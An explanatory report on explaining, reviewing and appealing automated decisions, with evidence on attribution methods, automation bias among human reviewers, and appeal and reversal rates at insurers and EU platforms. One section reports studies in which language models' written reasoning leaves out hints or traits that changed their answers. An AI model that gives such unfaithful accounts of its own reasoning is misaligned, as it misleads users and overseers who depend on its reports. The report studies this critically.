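Even an attentive reader can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate explanation. An explanation of the applicant's score can list the points each feature added or subtracted. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, instead compares her with an average applicant. For a simple weighted formula, it multiplies each weight by the difference between her value and the average. Suppose the average applicant earns €50,000, owes €20,000 and has 0.5 missed payments.

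| Feature | Points in the formula | Contribution compared with the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +6 | 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 |
| Missed payment | −3 | −3 × (1 − 0.5) = −1.5 |
| Debt | −1 | −1 × (1 − 2) = +1 |
| Total | 2 | −4.5 |

Both columns are correct. The second explains why she scored 4.5 points less than the average applicant, who scores 6.5. But the main problem appears to be the missed payment in the first column and her income in the second. If the missed payment belongs to her namesake, a letter that gives only the main reason from the second column will not show her the error.

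Different models can also have different explanations for the same decision. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35 percent of comparisons, the models ranked the features very differently, with a correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. In one example, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, but one relies most on prior convictions and the other on age. Each explanation may be true of its own model, but the disagreement means that a defendant should not read either one as a fact about what makes people reoffend.

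A deployer can hide a factor in its decision through its choice of which counterfactual to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 who is refused a loan. If the bank prefers the counterfactual that changes the fewest features, it should tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man. To hide the role of gender, it can say that it prefers the counterfactual with the smallest overall distance from her actual details. It would then tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older.

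Both rules are standard, so neither looks suspicious. Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure can struggle to detect this kind of selection, because ordinary differences between counterfactuals are often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards. A regulator could make the bank commit to a rule before seeing any applications.

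### The reasons a language model gives

A language model's explanation of its own decision may be fluent and plausible but leave out what changed the result. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the real causes of the output. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which researchers add one detail to a case, such as the word "secretly" in a case about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the model's judgement changes but its explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, the explanation is unfaithful.

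Yanda Chen and colleagues used a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint an average of 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures show that the problem can be serious but don't measure how common it is today.

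*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for finding characteristics that affect a model's decisions but do not appear in its stated reasoning. It applies the method to hiring, university admissions and loans, including 2,500 invented loan applications. A lender could run such a test before letting a language model write refusal letters.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also doubts that models' explanations of themselves are faithful, but argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit these explanations. For example, removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output, and nobody would expect the model to list the comma among its reasons. This objection is weaker when the changed detail is a hint at the answer or an applicant's ethnicity, because a reader would want to know if either affected the output.

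Readers can't easily tell when an explanation is invented. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a different model wrote one-sided arguments after the first model had answered. Participants said that 83 percent of these arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57 percent for the first model's own reasoning. When they found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent judged correctly when they did not find it helpful. The problems differed between these cases, but feeling that they understood an answer did not guarantee that participants judged it correctly.

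### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they make an answer easier to check. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. A line drawn through the maze would let people confirm this much faster than they could solve the maze themselves, while a list of the features that led to the answer would not help them confirm it. If the line crosses a wall, they know that the explanation is wrong, though the maze may still have another way out.

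Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were public. The tasks also differed, since the five successes involved tasks such as trivia and mazes, while the failures included lending and predicting reoffending.

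Lending decisions are hard to check because, as Fok and Weld point out, one of two borrowers with identical applications may repay while the other defaults. The usual kinds of explanation also can't prove an error in the applicant's case, since they show only that the model errs on some similar case.

The applicant can still check the facts. Fok and Weld discuss only people who use advice, but their argument suggests that an adverse-decision notice should give facts specific enough to check. "Poor payment history" gives the applicant little to check. "One payment missed on 14 March on a credit card ending 2207, reported by this credit bureau" lets her look at her statements and discover that she never had the card. A complete list of the facts used would also show her that the lender did not know about her stay in hospital, but it would not let her check the weight given to missed payments.

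A notice could also state how uncertain the model was, which Huang and Grote think could help someone argue for overturning a decision. This is useful only if the figure is reliable. Warren and colleagues chose claims for which the stated certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right, yet participants used 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of the low-certainty ones.

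### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would ask people to judge decisions about themselves. Volunteers could bring their own credit files, and researchers could insert errors into half of the files before running a lending model. Each person would get one decision, in a letter that either gave the decision alone or added the main reasons, a counterfactual, or every recorded fact with its date and source. They would earn money for correctly deciding whether to challenge the result. The researchers would measure understanding, perceived fairness and trust separately.

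The researchers would also have to count challenges to correct decisions. A letter that doubles the number of challenges to both correct and wrong refusals encourages complaints without helping people tell which refusals are wrong. If half the people with a wrong decision normally recognise that it is wrong, the researchers would need about 390 such people for each version of the letter to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 60 percent.

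Volunteers who know about the experiment may read more carefully than real applicants, so a lender should then repeat it with real applicants, randomly assigning which version of the letter each one receives. Independent reviewers would have to check the files of people who did not complain as well as those who did. If one refusal in 20 rested on a factual error, the lender would need about 7,800 refusals for each version of the letter. To find refusals that were wrong because of the model, the lender would also have to approve a random sample of refused applicants and see whether they repaid.

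If the letter with dated facts led more people to challenge wrong refusals but not correct ones, lawmakers would have good reason to require it. If none of the letters had this effect, lawmakers would have to rely more on people other than the applicant to find the lender's mistakes.

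## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Laws that require human review assume that a reviewer will notice when a decision is wrong. But automation bias can lead her to accept a wrong output. She can also reject correct outputs out of distrust for the system, known as algorithm aversion. A reviewer who does both may look independent without making decisions more accurate.

### Experts who see a wrong answer

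Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent. Some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions improved accuracy.

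*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about who qualifies for food assistance. Some caseworkers worked alone, and others saw chatbot suggestions that were between 53 and 100 percent accurate. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, from the 38 percent that caseworkers achieved on the same questions alone. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 75 to 30 percent, although that comparison used only four questions.

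The caseworkers also ignored correct suggestions. Even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hardest questions correctly. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy. The suggestions still raised average scores from 49 to 70 percent, even though the caseworkers could not tell when the chatbot was wrong.

People who review text drafted by a language model have similar trouble. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

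In a field trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes doctors wrote with a language model's help and notes written without it. This suggests that doctors do not always copy what a model writes, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did somewhat worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (Hedges' g = −0.23), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

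The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same procedure for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
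| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The same pattern appears with newer, generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

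These averages are a good reason not to ask people to second-guess every output of a system that is more accurate than they are. They are less relevant to appeals, where a reviewer may have evidence that the system lacks, such as the loan applicant's discharge letter.

### Professionals who oversee hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals prevent a biased system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people playing the part of applicants added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of an investment's return to share with the lender. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They could earn more by choosing people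 who had done well at the adding task or shared more of the return.

Some professionals chose without help. Others saw grades from an AI that used gender and nationality, or from one that ignored both. The first AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which AI's grades they were seeing.

Participants followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and they favoured men with the biased one. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

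However, participants often went against the AI's grades. Even when it graded one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the biased AI more often when its bias matched their own preferences. The support for this conclusion is weak, because participants' preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

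The experiment was a hard test for human oversight, because participants saw only six facts about each applicant, all of which the biased AI had used. They could not phone a referee or read a document. In later interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A lender's own reviewers might be unwilling for the same reason.

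### Doctors who signed denials in batches

Some reviewers cannot catch errors because they never open the file. ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software marked a claim for denial if the patient's diagnosis was not on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for that test or procedure, and a doctor then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

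One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, or about 3,000 each working day. Reviewing one day's denials at five minutes each would have taken 250 hours. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how many such cases they had cleared.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. Two members later sued the company in California, according to the medical newspaper The Hospitalist.

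The doctors had no contrary evidence in front of them to overlook, so automation bias explains little here. Former employees said the procedure saved Cigna the cost of opening files. More careful doctors would have made little difference unless Cigna had also given them the records and far fewer cases.

### Call screeners who corrected wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. A fault made some scores wrong, mostly by a small amount. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

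Staff did not follow the software blindly, or they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score at the same rate. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers who visited the families then offered services in more than half of the first group of investigations, compared with 15 percent of the second. The staff therefore seem to have picked out the more serious cases.

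Staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate calls with the highest scores. They still chose not to investigate 34 percent of these calls, and 43 percent of those that the fault had wrongly placed in this category. But they also took the software into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71 percent of the calls that it should have put in this category, up from 58 percent of similar calls before.

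The staff had information the software lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history in the county's records. The fault made the software read some entries as zero, but staff could still see the correct ones. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start after such a tool arrives would do as well.

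A score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have produced, so the study cannot show whether staff noticed errors in the model's own assessment of a family. Staff were also better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. But the study examined real decisions with serious consequences, whereas most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

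### Why reviewers miss errors

The contrast between Allegheny County and the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that reviewers are much better at catching the system's errors when they have independent information. If the lender's reviewer can open the credit bureau's file, for example, she may notice that the missed payment belongs to someone with a different date of birth.

Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A more accurate lending model could therefore make its reviewers less likely to spot its remaining mistakes.

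Time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely more on automated advice, according to research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is hard to check.

Reviewers may also have more to lose by overriding a system than by following it. If the lender's reviewer overturns a refusal and the applicant defaults, she can be held responsible, but if she upholds the refusal, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Allegheny County's rule had a similar effect, since staff needed permission to ignore a very high score but not to act on one.

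People may override a system more often for some groups than for others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in who went to jail. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff were less willing to follow the software for one race than for another.

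A reviewer who cannot prevent errors may still take the blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature, although software had selected the claims. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns organisations against adding a human to deflect accountability. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if she had the evidence, time and authority to decide differently.

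### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that having reviewers decide before they see the system's output reduces excessive reliance on it. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach alongside other ways of forcing people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when they saw only explanations, but they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

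Having people make their own judgment before they see a system's answer does not always stop them from following its errors. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people made a guess and then saw a language model's answer. They moved towards that answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right, and the experiment found no benefit for overall accuracy. People who also saw arguments did better when the model was wrong.

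Having reviewers decide before they see the system's score is awkward for appeals because the reviewer already knows that the system refused the applicant. The lender could avoid this by mixing appeals with approved applications and hiding the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

Planted test cases may help reviewers catch rare errors. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again. Airports use a related method, inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. But finding a weapon in an image is very different from finding a mistake in a loan file, so a deployer should test the method on its own reviewers.

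A second reviewer helps only if she works independently. If two reviewers each catch half of all errors, together they will catch three quarters if they do not influence each other, but only half if the second always agrees with the first. In flight simulations in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated instructions. Training about automation bias reduced those mistakes, but not failures to notice problems the system had missed.

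Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a vitamin D deficiency. When the company reviewed the case again, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would have required a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

A deployer can also give reviewers more time by sending them only doubtful cases. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women. Software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores to two, and the radiologists also saw the software's assessment. They did 44 percent less reading and found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in a group of the same size where two radiologists read every image.

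How many cases people need to review depends on how well the system identifies its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76 percent reliable, people had to review 39 percent of one system's cases but 30 percent of the other's.

Sending only uncertain cases to reviewers would not help the loan applicant whose file contains her namesake's missed payment. The formula would not flag her score of 2 as doubtful, because nothing in the data looks unusual. She would still need a way to ask for a review herself.

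In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend examining reviewers' overrides for bias, telling reviewers how their decisions turned out, and monitoring the final results as well as the AI's output. They did not test these measures, but the Kentucky study shows why a deployer should monitor overrides.

### What a deployer should measure

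A deployer cannot show that review works by counting how often reviewers agree with or overrule the system. Suppose that 50 of the lender's 1,000 refusals are wrong, and three reviewers each examine all 1,000.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals reversed | Correct refusals reversed | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 50 |
| Careful | 30 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 30 |
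| Generous | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 105 |

The reviewer who upholds everything is right 95 percent of the time but adds nothing. The generous reviewer catches the most errors, yet more than doubles the number of wrong decisions. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if:

p × c > (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer reverses, and f is the share of correct decisions that she reverses. If 5 percent of refusals are wrong and she catches 60 percent of them, she must reverse fewer than about 3.2 percent of the correct ones for review to do more good than harm. If a wrongly approved loan costs four times as much as a wrongly refused one, the limit is about 0.8 percent. The limit is much higher if half the decisions she reviews are wrong, which is a strong reason to concentrate review on decisions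 that are likely to be wrong.

To estimate c and f, the lender needs cases where it knows the right answer. It can plant errors in old files and mix those files into reviewers' ordinary work. It can also have independent investigators re-examine a random sample of real decisions, including those that its reviewers upheld. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that reviewers catch.

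The lender should also compare the system alone, reviewers who cannot see its output and reviewers who can, using the same cases. If reviewers do better without the output, the lender should hide it until they have decided. It should report results separately for different groups of applicants, since a reviewer could have a good average while correcting wrongful refusals for men but not for women.

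Records of time spent and documents opened can show that a review lasted only 1.2 seconds, but not that a longer one was effective. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden fault. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more faults on some than on others.

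## Who appeals and how often decisions are reversed

A right to appeal protects people only if those with a good case use it and win. American health insurers and online platforms in the European Union publish some of the best figures on how often people appeal and win. In both fields, a large share of appeals succeed. This share, the reversal rate, covers only decisions that were appealed, so it is not the share of all decisions that were wrong.

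### Denials of medical treatment

Medicare Advantage is the private version of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorisation for many expensive treatments, meaning they must approve the treatment before the patient gets it. The latest complete figures, for 2024, come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health research organisation KFF.

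| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Insurers therefore overturned about 9 percent of their denials, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. Among appealed denials, the reversal rate ranged from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene. Some reversals may have happened because the doctor supplied a document missing from the original request, not because the insurer misjudged the information it had. But an insurer that overturns 95.5 percent of appealed denials should probably ask for missing documents before denying a request.

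Insurers now have to publish some prior authorization figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers in 2025. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials that were appealed. The reversal rate was 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which mainly covers people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace.

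The Medicare Advantage denial rates of 7.7 percent for 2024 and 12 percent for 2025 can't be compared directly because the method changed. Insurers had to publish only percentages for 2025, so KFF weighted them by number of members rather than requests. In 2024, Elevance received 3 requests per member and denied 4.2 percent, while UnitedHealth received 1 per member and denied 12.8 percent. If the two had equal membership, weighting by members would give an average denial rate of 8.5 percent, but they would have denied only about 6.4 percent of their combined requests. The change in method may also explain part of the fall in the reversal rate.

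Appeals may succeed more often in Medicare Advantage because an outside reviewer automatically examines every denial that an insurer upholds. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this review encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal. The other two programmes have no automatic outside medical review.

None of these figures separates algorithmic decisions from others. Insurers use AI to help review requests but report those requests together with ones that staff handled alone. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied using AI or similar technology. Since January 2026, the government has been testing AI for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare in six states. That trial could provide much better evidence if officials publish its denials and appeals separately.

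### Complaints to online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people two ways to challenge a platform's decision without going to court. Under Article 20, they can complain to the platform for free if it removed their post, suspended their account or left up something they had reported. Under Article 21, they can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Platforms must cooperate with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

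According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had complained to platforms about 165 million decisions by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30 percent of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the platforms' official reports, gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025, with platforms reversing 39.1 percent (17.7 million) of the 45.3 million decisions for which they reported a result.

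The reversal rate was 9.6 percent at YouTube, 46.2 percent at TikTok and 93.5 percent at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube's rate may be lower than TikTok's because it makes fewer mistakes, because its users complain about more decisions that were right, or because its reviewers miss more errors. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but did not report the outcome of any of them.

Unlike the insurance figures, some of these figures clearly cover mostly automated decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. Other platforms' records are harder to interpret. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the platforms' reports with the individual decisions they file in a public EU database. Facebook and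 Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its decisions there as manual, although it supposedly made them the same day users posted the content.

### Winning by default

Few people take their dispute to an independent body. In the second half of 2025, these bodies received 14,989 disputes, or about one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. Of the 7,770 decisions, 85.5 percent went against the platform, many of them only because the platform didn't send the evidence.

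Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions the dispute body made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72 percent of them, the platform did not provide the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. When it could examine the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59 percent of the time.

The problem was worst for people who had lost their accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content it needed for fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in 35 percent of those cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile description. In 2025, YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, according to Black Belt News Network. YouTube has since begun to send some content.

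User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has had similar difficulties. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in disputes where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it made 66 percent of its decisions without the necessary information. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells content moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But their figures also show that a favourable ruling can achieve little. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases against TikTok and less than 7 percent of cases against Meta's platforms.

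A default ruling is a reasonable penalty for a platform that withholds evidence, but nobody has examined whether the platform's decision was wrong. If the platform ignores the ruling, the user is still locked out. Counting these rulings as corrected errors therefore overstates both how often platforms are wrong and how much the dispute bodies help.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The reversal rate on appeal is a poor estimate of the overall error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those who received a decision. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls it the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate".

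Suppose the lender refuses 20,000 applicants in a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of those wrongly refused, 10 percent appeal (100 people), and of the other 19,000, 2 percent appeal (380 people). The reviewers recognise 80 percent of the wrong refusals that are appealed and never overturn a correct one, so they reverse 80 decisions.

- Error rate: 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5%
- Reversal rate: 80 ÷ 480 = 17%
- Share of wrong refusals corrected: 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%

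The appeals procedure is good at directing reviewers to errors, since 21 percent of the decisions they see are wrong, compared with 5 percent overall. The reversal rate is more than three times the overall error rate. But most of the people the procedure could help never use it, and 920 wrong refusals stand.

The reversal rate can also change even if the lender's decisions stay the same. In every row of this table, the lender wrongly refuses the same 1,000 applications.

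| Wrongly refused people who appeal | Others who appeal | Errors that reviewers recognise | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 80% | 17% | 920 |
| 10% | 2% | 50% | 10% | 950 |
| 50% | 2% | 80% | 45% | 600 |
| 30% | 20% | 80% | 6% | 760 |

A lender could present the fall from 17 to 10 percent as evidence that its decisions had improved, although its reviewers had got worse. The last row has the lowest reversal rate in the table, but the lender corrects three times as many errors as in the first row.

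The same gap appears in real decisions in Medicare Advantage. In a 2022 report, the health department's inspector general examined a random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13 percent of denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019, and insurers overturned more than 80 percent of those. The reversal rate was therefore about six times the estimated error rate. But only about 6 percent of all denials were overturned, so even if every reversal corrected a real error, probably more than half of the wrong denials stood.

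TikTok reversed more decisions than its reported precision would suggest. It reported a precision of 0.976 for its automated moderation, which means that the system was right in 97.6 percent of the cases where it acted and wrong in 2.4 percent. TikTok could still reverse 46.2 percent of the decisions users complained about, because it decided only 15.4 million complaints and took 259 million actions on its own initiative. But its 7.1 million reversals equal more than 2.7 percent of those actions, which exceeds the 2.4 percent error rate even before counting mistakes that nobody complained about.

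The two figures may not cover the same decisions. Some complaints probably concerned actions from before July, decisions by human moderators, or posts that TikTok had left up. The comparison is still a good reason for an outsider to check TikTok's precision figure, but it doesn't prove the figure is wrong.

### Why people do not appeal

Many people don't know that they can appeal, or doubt that anyone will answer. In a study published in 2018, Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) reports that 230 of them had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some who didn't appeal said they didn't know how or didn't expect a response. Those who appealed complained of missing instructions, no reply and no access to a human. The respondents came from a project that collected reports of online censorship, so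 they were probably more willing to complain than most users.

The DSA has made appealing easier, but people still face obstacles. In 2025, Appeals Centre Europe called dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret". People who find one may still choose the wrong procedure. User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because it considered the dispute outside the scope of Article 21. Hungary's dispute body turned away people whose accounts had been suspended by platforms after a hacking incident, because it could not identify a separate decision for them to challenge.

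In October 2025, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta did not let people attach evidence to their appeals (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Someone who needed to prove that a Facebook page was theirs, for example, could not submit a document. Meta denied breaking the law but later offered changes, which the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026).

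To discourage misuse, the DSA also requires platforms to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms imposed 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them on YouTube. Some limit is necessary, but suspensions may also block valid complaints, and YouTube's figures don't show how often that happens.

Patients may be too ill to gather medical records, and KFF notes that appeals can be complicated and slow for doctors too. Someone who needs treatment this week may pay for it, accept a cheaper alternative or go without. If the people with the least time and money are the least likely to appeal, even accurate reviewers will mostly correct errors in other people's cases.

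### What makes an appeal seem fair

People who expect a fair hearing have more reason to appeal, so the design of the appeal procedure could affect who uses it. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite earlier research in which people thought an appeal was less fair if the original decision-maker also judged it. They also cite an experiment in which people who could correct or appeal an algorithm's division of goods among a group thought the result was fairer.

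An experiment published in 2020 by Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several kinds of appeal against Facebook moderation decisions with no appeal at all. None of the appeals made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, people often objected to automated moderation itself or to the platform's inconsistency, which an appeal about one decision could not resolve.

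This contrasts with Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment, in which people rated the procedure higher when they could contest a refusal. The results may differ because people already had opinions about Facebook, whereas the bank was fictional. But the experiments also used different decisions and questions, so comparing them can't show whether trust in the organisation explains the difference.

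In a 2022 study, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer, and rated human review with participation as the fairest option. Their reasons included dignity and being properly understood, but also a better chance of winning. Someone who prefers a human reviewer may therefore be hoping for leniency rather than accuracy.

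### Appeals written by chatbots

Language models make it much easier to write an appeal. Services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health use them to draft letters to American insurers, and patients can also ask an ordinary chatbot to draft a reply to a denial letter. This could help people who have a good case but don't know the rules or struggle with formal writing. But a chatbot can invent a medical study or misstate what a policy covers, and it can write a persuasive letter for someone who has no case.

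The public figures don't yet show what effect this has had. People appealed 11.7 percent of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024. KFF could not report the share for 2025 because insurers did not have to disclose how many appeals they received. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but in the meantime it had started accepting disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts.

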